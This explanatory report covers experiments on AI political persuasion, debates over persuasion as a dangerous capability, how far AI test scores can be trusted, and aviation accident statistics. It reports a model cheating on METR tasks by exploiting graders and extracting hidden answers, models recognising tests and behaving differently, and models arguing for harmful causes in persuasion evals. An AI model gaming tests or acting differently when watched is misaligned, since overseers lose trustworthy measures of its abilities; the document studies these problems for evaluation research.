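People may hold their choice of president more firmly than their views on a housing policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change people's choice of candidate during real campaigns. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections.

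On a 100-point scale of preference between the two Americans, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The pro-Trump AI moved Harris voters 1.5 points the other way, and the shifts in Canada and Poland were about 10 points, as the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now reports. The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The answers show how much the choice of comparison affects the headline number:

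| The AI argued for | Difference from people who talked to the rival's AI (points) | Change from the same people's earlier answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Trump | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 | 7.2 |

Both columns give the rise in the share of people who said they would vote for the candidate. The first is larger because the rival's AI was pulling people away at the same time. The second is closer to what one campaign would gain by using a chatbot if its opponent didn't use one. Telling the AI to avoid facts and evidence again weakened its effect, reducing Poilievre's gain in the second column from 7.2 points to 2.5.

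Some of the effect came from mobilising supporters. When the AI backed their own candidate, it raised the stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 points among Harris supporters, even though at least half of the participants had already put that likelihood at 100%.

The AI had instructions to stick to facts and could search the web, but its statements supporting Trump scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy on a 100-point scale than its statements supporting Harris. Another AI did the scoring and could have been politically biased, so the researchers had a balanced group of about 800 Democrats and Republicans review its verdicts on 80 statements. On average, the group agreed with every verdict. Twelve other models produced a similar gap. In Canada and Poland, the AIs supporting the right-wing candidate were also less accurate, but by only about 5 or 6 points.

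### AI against debaters and canvassers

These results don't show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study for UK AISI and the University of Oxford, compared the two directly. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 typed conversations with either an AI or a person, without being told which.

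| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the ten policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no individual in any group did reliably better than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

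The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they used about 50% more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could have been chance.

Making the AI write more slowly and briefly had a much larger effect. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted almost 90% of the variation in persuasiveness.

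The AI's advantage therefore seems to come more from how much it writes than from rhetorical skill, and the experiment's rules favoured writing more. Nobody could paste in text, so debaters couldn't use prepared answers as a real campaign worker might. The canvassers' professional experience was in talking to people rather than typing. The claim that AI is more persuasive than experts is well supported for typed chat between strangers, but the experiments don't show whether it holds on a doorstep or over the phone.

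Their last experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence. Giving away a few pence of an unexpected bonus is very different from changing a vote, but the result answers the objection that people only move a slider to please the researchers.

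### Cheaper tests and what they lose

The experiments against human experts took seven months, so a developer who needs a result before the next release will look for something faster. Some topics can't ethically be tested on people at all, such as how many volunteers a chatbot can talk into joining a terrorist group. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) review the substitutes for human experiments in *It's the Thought that Counts*.

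The mildest shortcut keeps human judges but drops the conversation. One set of people supplies the context and another rates how persuasive the AI's text is, as in a test that OpenAI based on the internet forum ChangeMyView. This leaves out the back-and-forth, which added 3.6 points to GPT-4.5's persuasive effect in the *Science* experiments. Kowal and colleagues also worry that the text is no longer tailored to the individual. The 0.4-point effect of personal information suggests that this loss is smaller, but replying to an objection someone has just raised is also tailoring, and it requires a live conversation.

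A second AI can replace the human judges and rate thousands of messages in an hour, but attempts to match such ratings to human judgements have had limited success. The reply-picking model in the *Science* experiments is a useful check on this method because it was an AI judge with unusually good training data, drawn from 56,283 real conversations. Its choices made open models clearly more persuasive. They added little for the commercial models, which most need testing, perhaps because those models' candidate replies were too alike.

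In a fully simulated test, an AI model also takes the place of the people being persuaded. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, for example, one model tries to get another to hand over money. Researchers can repeat such a test as often as they like, on any topic, without harming anyone. But the test measures how language models respond to persuasion, and many researchers dispute that models respond as people do. A model may be persuaded by an argument that would annoy a voter, or refuse because of its safety training where a person would be tempted.

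Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) counts a model's attempts to persuade rather than its successes. It uses 600 statements in six categories, ranging from harmless facts through conspiracy theories to incitement to violence. One model is instructed to persuade a user of a statement, a second plays the user, who starts out strongly doubtful, and a third classifies whether the first model's latest message is an attempt to persuade. Human annotators largely agreed with the third model's classifications. Many leading models frequently argued for harmful positions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS.

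APE does not measure effect, so a clumsy paragraph counts as much as one that would convince thousands. Because the model is told to persuade, APE is closer to a test of whether safeguards hold, like the refusal tests for cyber requests, though Kowal and colleagues describe it as measuring propensity. To measure propensity in the sense of acting unasked, researchers would have to look for persuasion in ordinary conversations where nobody had requested it.

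### From a paid survey to an election

Participants in the main experiments were paid to take part. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues call voluntary attention a critical bottleneck, because long conversations full of information work best but are also the hardest to get people to have. People who join online studies may also be more willing than others to hear out a stranger. They may have been less guarded than real voters. According to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the election study, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but according to the study's supplement, the American participants were told that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact.

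Each participant heard from one AI, with nobody arguing the other side, whereas voters in a real campaign hear from both sides. If two campaigns used equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect might cancel out, but it might not if only one campaign had them.

The effects also fade. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a figure of about a third for the American election study. The contest with human experts had a follow-up in September 2026. Among the 2,782 participants who rated the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation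 decision four and a half months later.

These figures come from different studies, but together they suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If 40% of the remaining effect survived each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the measured figure was about 14%. For an election, the timing of a conversation may matter more than the rate of decay. A conversation in January would have little effect on a vote in November, but the effect of one in the last week of the campaign would have almost no time to fade. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

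None of these experiments measured how people voted. Political scientists have tested older campaign methods by measuring votes or surveying voters in the field. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) pooled 49 field experiments. Its best estimate of the average effect of contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. Early contact could shift opinion when the effect was measured immediately, but the shift faded before election day. Vargiu and Nai give less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of the effect of political advertising.

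The 3.9-point change among likely Trump voters is on a scale of preference, while the estimate for advertising concerns votes, so comparing the two doesn't show that chatbots are several times stronger than advertisements. The stated votes in the American experiment, which moved by 1.4 and 2.1 points, are a fairer comparison, but they still come from people who were paid to pay attention. Long conversations can work outside surveys, however. Earlier field experiments with human canvassers found lasting changes in political attitudes, and a chatbot resembles a canvasser more than it does a television advertisement.

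Some campaigns reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. In a field experiment, researchers could randomly choose which voters receive these conversations and then survey both groups near election day. No incident record exists for persuasion, so without such trials the size of the effect in real elections is unknown. It could be near zero or large enough to decide a close race.

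### Should persuasion have a danger threshold?

AI companies disagree about whether to treat persuasion as a dangerous capability. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models for persuasion as well as for cybersecurity. It reserved the highest level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, when it revised the framework to track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

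Evidence published since then makes persuasion look more measurable, and a system that outdoes champion debaters is arguably new. The main argument for leaving persuasion out is that the harm may not be severe enough. No experiment links a 13-point shift in a survey to harm on the scale OpenAI describes, and most of the shift is gone within a year. But an election result stands even if voters later change their minds. A campaign could also avoid OpenAI's limits by downloading a small model and training it to persuade.

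Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google reported two months later that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached it. Because the definition focuses on harm, a persuasive but harmless chatbot wouldn't qualify. But the definition sets no minimum number of points by which beliefs must change, and the experiments above can't supply one because they measure opinions, not harm.

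The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most capable models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which gave the European Commission enforcement powers over these models from August 2026. OpenAI signed the code and so agreed to assess harmful manipulation, which its own framework no longer tracks.

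*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Holden Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) proposes a threshold based on cost, which a model would cross by dramatically increasing how much professional persuasion achieves per dollar. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI was more persuasive than human canvassers who earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. If the persuader were the only expense, AI might already have crossed Karnofsky's threshold for typed chat. But the researchers also paid the people on the other side of the conversation, at about £12 an hour, and a campaign would have to find its own way to keep voters talking for 14 minutes.

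## How far a test score can be trusted

Developers and governments use test scores to decide how to release a model, so it matters how wrong a score can be. The testing methods have several separate faults, so calling them rudimentary doesn't show how far off a score can be. A fault can make a score too low or too high, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Researchers who study measurement ask three questions about a test: whether repeating it would give the same result (*reliability*), whether it measures the concept it claims to measure (*construct validity*), and whether the result carries over to real conditions (*external validity*). Both definitions of validity come from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

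In the invented example from the first section, the dental agent broke into 12 of 20 test networks. The score is unreliable if a second laboratory repeats the test and gets 7. It lacks construct validity if the agent had seen the networks' passwords in training, and external validity if real dental practices have defences that the test networks didn't have.

### Ten runs on one network

Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company attack, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, and a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10 in May. Because results vary by chance, ten runs of each are too few to show that the true success rate doubled. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, is about 7% to 65% for 3 of 10 and about 26% to 88% for 6 of 10, so the two intervals overlap across most of their length. If both checkpoints had a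 true rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

Separating observed rates of 30% and 60% would take about 50 runs each. If the rates stayed the same, their confidence intervals would then be about 18% to 45% and 45% to 74%, and would no longer overlap. With 50 runs each, a standard statistical test would also have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per run on AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, 50 runs would cost about $8,400 in computing, which is little for a range that took five months to build.

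Even 500 runs would cover only one network. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the tasks in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar tasks. For *n* tasks with *k* runs each, the uncertainty in generalized accuracy has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks) / n + (variance between runs of the same task) / (n × k)

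Repeating the same tasks reduces only the uncertainty from variation between runs, and testers need to add tasks to reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In one of NIST's examples, a group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and problems about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy problems, the models' results on the table problems varied less when the same problem was repeated but more from one problem to another. A tester with money for more measurements should therefore add new table problems, whereas repeating problems would help more on the fallacy test.

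AISI's estimates of long time horizons rely on only six tasks, all of which Mythos Preview solved every time. If those six were a random sample of all tasks of that length, the result would still be consistent with a model that could solve only 54% of them. The large persuasion experiments are much less limited by sample size, because they had thousands of participants and covered hundreds of political positions.

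### When the scoring rule decides the result

A single set of test runs can also produce very different results. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from its suite of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

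METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon under three rules:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
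|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none published |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, the ones that show where a strong model starts to fail. Without that data, the upper limit rose to more than five years of full-time work.

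Nobody knows whether Sol could have solved those tasks without cheating. The first row counts every cheating attempt as a failure and the last row counts every one as a success, so they are best read as rough lower and upper limits on Sol's honest ability, each with its own sampling error. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a laboratory with different instructions could get a different horizon under the same scoring rule.

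METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Using other evidence was sensible, but the scores came from the company under evaluation. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

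Cheating is even harder to score in a cyber test, because breaking into computers is the skill being tested. A model that steals the answer from the scoring software has shown some of that skill. But a real victim's network has no answer file, so the theft doesn't show that the model could have completed the attack.

### Remembered answers

Coding tests provide the best-documented cases of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a test's tasks or answers in training. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to try to elicit memorized details from three other models.

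GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all memorized some of the test problems. GPT-5.2 produced the original programmer's fix from a snippet of one problem's description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment in the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a problem from its ID. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

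Contamination can make scores too high on cyber tests as easily as on coding tests. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on the version of ExploitBench with recent vulnerabilities, possibly because contamination had raised its score on the other version.

A model can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped a later coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Cutting off internet access prevents some of this, but testers also have to remove any answers left in the test environment.

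### Faulty tasks

The same audit of SWE-bench Verified found that many of the problems were broken. OpenAI had created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate problem. For the audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

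About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. A model that solved all the others, but neither guessed nor remembered the details missing from the faulty ones, would therefore score about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so further gains were becoming hard to interpret.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so it was much more likely to find tests that rejected good answers than tests that accepted bad ones. Problems that o3 passed with an incomplete fix would usually have been outside the sample.

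OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, and a separate group of software engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

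This time, some faults could lower scores and others could raise them. Some tests were too strict, and some instructions were vague or misleading. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

The overall scores are also evidence that models were passing broken tasks. If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, but the best pass rate was 80.3%. If OpenAI's estimate is right, the top-scoring model passed broken tasks amounting to about a tenth of the test, whether by guessing, remembering or getting past a weak check.

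Cyber tests can contain similar faults. Anyone who reads the Zero Energy result as a measure of a complete intrusion would overestimate the models' ability, because the test contained a configuration mistake.

### Weak elicitation

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the best a model can do and how it performs on a particular test. This gap makes scores too low, and one of its most easily measured causes is the amount of computing power.

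The Decoder reports results from 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A fixed token limit therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first, even if the model has the skill to complete them. With AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest cyber tasks but not the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved that one on every attempt too.

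AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same thing on cyber ranges. Across the seven models it compared, performance rose with the logarithm of computing power, with no plateau, so each tenfold increase in computing power added roughly the same amount of progress. A score at 100 million tokens measures only what a model can do with that many tokens, and an attacker who can pay for more might get further.

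*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models usually made better use of large compute budgets. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore show a modest improvement between generations where a well-funded attacker would see a large one. The study also found that scores on some tests depended on whether the software reported a wrong answer to the model and let it try again, so two laboratories could get different scores for the same model on the same tasks.

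More computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. A model trying to persuade someone can't check its work so easily, because it may not know whether it has changed the listener's mind. Extra computing power doesn't always help. On a set of medical questions, models stopped improving within the usual computing budget.

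Elicitation can also make a score too high if testers tune their prompts on the tasks they use for the final result. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same ten tasks, and the model has an even chance of solving each task with any prompt. If the results are independent, there is about a 68% chance that at least one prompt will score 8 or more out of 10. That high score would be due to luck, so reporting it would overstate the model's ability. The International Network calls tuning and scoring on the same tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score.

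### Tests that models have outgrown

When a model solves nearly every task, the test gives only a lower bound on its ability. The short cyber tasks have reached this point. AISI can still use them to compare models from different years, but only because it keeps the token limit.

Tests can become outdated within months. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its tasks on correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts.

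This weakens a common argument for releasing a model, which is that a system that fails the tests can't do much harm. A high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer cite a low score as evidence of safety and has to show that its safeguards work instead. Transformer calls the tests of those safeguards "rudimentary", but doesn't use the word for capability tests.

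### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that a simulation has no real consequences. Evaluation awareness is mainly a problem of external validity, especially for tests of propensity, which depend on the model behaving as it ordinarily would.

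It is uncertain how much a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added or removed this reasoning. Doing so changed how often models took covert actions in one set of experiments, but had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models in another.

Correlations also don't establish whether suspecting a test makes a model behave more safely. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made the model more careful, but the most obviously dangerous episodes could also have been easier both to recognise as tests and to refuse. *SayDo* found no systematic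 effect of test awareness on outcomes.

A test can be unrealistic even if no model recognises it as a test. Scores from a cyber range without defenders or an experiment with willing listeners can overstate real-world success, while a small token budget makes a score understate capability. These errors don't cancel out, because real-world success and capability are different things.

### What the proposed repairs can fix

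| Fault | Effect on the score | Mainly a problem of | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few runs or few tasks | Either way | Reliability | More of whichever is scarce, with confidence intervals |
| Disputed scoring rule | Either way | Reliability and construct validity | Choose the rule beforehand and show the alternatives |
| Remembered or copied answers | Too high | Construct validity | New, private tasks and a sealed test environment |
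| Faulty tasks | Either way | Construct validity | Expert review of tasks that models pass as well as those they fail |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Construct validity | Larger budgets and disclosure of what testers tried |
| Prompts tuned on the scored tasks | Too high | Construct validity | Separate tasks for tuning and scoring |
| Outgrown test | Too low | Construct validity | Harder tasks |
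| Recognised test | Either way | External validity | More realistic tests, though no complete repair exists |

NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. Its separate statistical report deals more directly with sampling error and recommends statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty together with each AI system's ability. These models often give narrower uncertainty intervals from the same data, but they need more assumptions. They can also help find suspicious questions, though they can't repair a task with a faulty answer key. On a set of advanced science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and how difficult the questions were for 22 language models. Irregular's difficulty labels for cyber tasks had a similar problem.

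Private tests reduce contamination. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, it is starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet help measure cyberattack or persuasion capabilities. CAISSI and Scale AI also keep their chemistry questions private. But outsiders can't check hidden tasks for mistakes. OpenAI's engineers needed the problem descriptions, the tests and the reference solutions to find the faults in the coding benchmarks. A private test therefore needs an auditor who has full access to it and doesn't work for a developer whose models take it.

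Reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, can reveal cheating or show that a low score came from a refusal, a formatting error or a misunderstood instruction. Automated scanners make this practical for thousands of runs, if people check a sample of the results. Testers must still decide how to score any cheating they find, as METR discovered. Transcripts also can't rule out that a model knew it was being tested but didn't say so.

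Readers can better judge how far to trust a score if testers disclose how they tried to elicit the model's best performance, though disclosure doesn't correct a score that is too low. Testers would need to report the prompts and settings they used, the computing budget, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. A graph of success rate against computing budget is more useful than a single score, because a line still rising at the largest budget shows that the test hasn't reached the model's limit.

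The International Network's guide covers most of these practices, but it is written for existing, automatically scored capability tests, such as question sets. It leaves agent tests, propensity tests and studies of human uplift to other documents, although many of its practices also apply to agents, according to the guide. Cyber ranges test agents and persuasion experiments measure changes in people, so the guide's advice fits them less well than it fits multiple-choice questions about security. Judgements about dangerous capabilities increasingly depend on these more realistic tests.

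## How aviation counts accidents and learns from near misses

Aviation authorities can calculate an accident rate because the law defines an accident precisely and requires operators to report every one. They divide the number of accidents by an estimate of how much flying took place. Near misses are far more common, and the industry collects them separately, through confidential reports and automatic recordings. These records can help the industry remove a danger before it kills anyone, but only if someone looks for it and has the authority to act.

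### What counts as an accident

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigations in Annex 13 to the treaty on civil aviation. The annex makes prevention the only purpose of an investigation and rules out assigning blame. The country where an accident happens normally leads, and the countries that registered or built the aircraft can take part. The American investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), supported three foreign aviation investigations in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

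The US federal regulation *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (eCFR, 1988) defines an aircraft accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off. A death counts if it comes within 30 days. A broken ankle is a serious injury, but a simple fracture of a finger isn't. Damage is substantial if it weakens the aircraft's structure or affects how it flies, and would normally need major repair. Dented skin doesn't count, nor does the failure of one engine if the damage is limited to that engine.

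In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. Eight people had minor injuries, so the event counted as an accident only because of the damage to the aircraft. In a total of all accidents, it counts the same as a crash that kills everyone on board, which is why most statistics also list fatal accidents separately.

An aviation *incident* is any event other than an accident that occurs in the operation of an aircraft and affects or could affect safety. It therefore includes near misses, which the US government's AI definitions treat separately from incidents. Operators must notify the NTSB immediately of every accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls or an airliner landing on a taxiway. These serious incidents also include some near misses in which a crew had to obey an automatic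 warning to avoid a collision. Operators must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but they file one for a serious incident on the list only if the NTSB asks. The duty to notify doesn't apply to aircraft operated by the armed forces.

NTSB also classifies each accident by its "defining event" and by the phase of flight in which that event happened. A joint team from ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), an American partnership of government and industry, developed the categories, according to NTSB's *Statistical Reviews*. Boeing lists the same categories in its yearly *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2025). These shared categories let researchers compare the same kind of accident across different makers' aircraft. In May, NTSB (2026) added its findings on causes and contributing factors to its public database.

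The NTSB counts accidents that involve suicide, sabotage, stolen aircraft or terrorism, but excludes them from its accident rate. The published rate therefore covers only unintentional accidents. This matters for any comparison with cyberattacks, which are deliberate.

### Recorders, investigators and recommendations

Airliners carry two recorders built to survive a crash. One stores speed, altitude and control movements, and the other stores cockpit sounds. After an accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage and all its records until the NTSB takes custody of them.

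The January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington, which killed 67 people, shows why the recorders matter. About 17 seconds before impact, the air traffic controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner. Jennifer Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chairwoman, gave Congress the investigators' full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The helicopter's recorder showed that someone on board had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". Without this recording, investigators would still have known the controller's instruction, but not that the crew had missed part of it.

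The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for American aviation and also runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a separate agency, so it can investigate the FAA's controllers and routes, as it had to after the Washington collision. It publishes the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations. In 2025 it adopted 1,436 investigation reports and issued 131 new recommendations, covering ships, railways, roads and pipelines as well as aircraft. Several people have proposed a similar board for cyberattacks.

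The NTSB can't force anyone to carry out a recommendation. It gives each one a public status, such as "Open—Acceptable Response", and its annual report lists the recommendations to the transport department classified as "Closed—Unacceptable Action". This can embarrass an agency that refuses. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB recommended that air tour operators in busy areas install equipment that receives other aircraft's positions and warns the pilot. In November 2024 the FAA replied that the existing requirements were adequate. The recommendation wouldn't have covered an airliner, but the NTSB later simulated the Washington collision with this kind of equipment and found that the airliner's crew would have had their first warning 59 seconds before impact instead of about 19.

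Investigations also take time. *NTSB Final Report* (Wood, 2026) notes that Annex 13 recommends a final report within twelve months where possible. The NTSB's board approved its findings on the Washington collision two days before the first anniversary. The agency had already issued two urgent recommendations, less than six weeks after the crash, to warn of a danger it considered intolerable.

### Working out an accident rate

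The simplest American accident rate to calculate is for general aviation, which covers private and other non-commercial flying. State Aviation Journal's *AOPA’s Air Safety Institute Releases 35th Richard G. McSpadden Report* gives 1,097 accidents in 2023, 186 of them fatal, based on figures from the safety institute of AOPA, a pilots' association. AVweb's *GA Accident Rates Fall, Flights Increase* gives 28.4 million flight hours for the same year.

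accident rate = 1,097 / 28,400,000 × 100,000 ≈ 3.86 per 100,000 flight hours

The same calculation for fatal accidents gives about 0.65.

To calculate an accident rate, the accidents and flight hours must cover the same kinds of flying. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* reports 1,216 accidents for all US civil aircraft in 2023 and 1,201 in 2024. Dividing the 2023 total by general aviation's hours would give a rate of 4.28 per 100,000 flight hours, which is 11% too high, because the total includes airline and charter accidents but the hours cover only general aviation.

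The number of hours flown is also less certain than the number of accidents, because the FAA estimates the hours, according to Voronoi, a chart site that uses NTSB data. If the true figure for 2023 were 10% lower, the accident rate would be about 4.3 instead of 3.86. The rate for 2022 was also 4.3, so an error of that size in only one year could account for the whole improvement. If the FAA made the same error in both years, both rates would be wrong, but the rate would still have fallen.

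Longer trends are safer to interpret. Claims Journal (2013) reports the NTSB's preliminary figures for 2012, when general aviation had 1,471 accidents, or 6.78 per 100,000 flight hours, which implies about 21.7 million hours. By 2023, accidents had fallen by 25% and hours had risen by 31%, so the rate had fallen by 43%. From 2011 to 2012, both total and fatal accidents rose, but the accident rate fell.

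### Why airlines have their own rate

American regulations cover airlines under Part 121, which applies to aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats and larger cargo planes. Part 135 covers commuter and charter flights in smaller aircraft. Nearly everything else is general aviation. An airline flight has two trained pilots, supported by a maintenance department and dispatchers who plan the flight, while a private flight may have one amateur pilot in a forty-year-old aeroplane.

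A figure that combined airline and private flying would not describe the risk of either. American civil aviation had 321 deaths in 2024, and none of them involved a scheduled commercial airline. A passenger who judged airline travel by that total would greatly overestimate the danger, and a private pilot who relied on the airlines' record would underestimate the risk of private flying.

| Type of flying | Period | Fatal accidents |
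|---|---|---|
| Airlines worldwide | 2012–2016 | 1 per 3.5 million flights |
| Airlines worldwide | 2021–2025 | 1 per 5.6 million flights |
| Major US airlines, scheduled | 2024 | None |
| US general aviation | 2023 | 0.65 per 100,000 hours |
| US general aviation | October 2025 to 24 August 2026 | 0.52 per 100,000 hours (estimate) |

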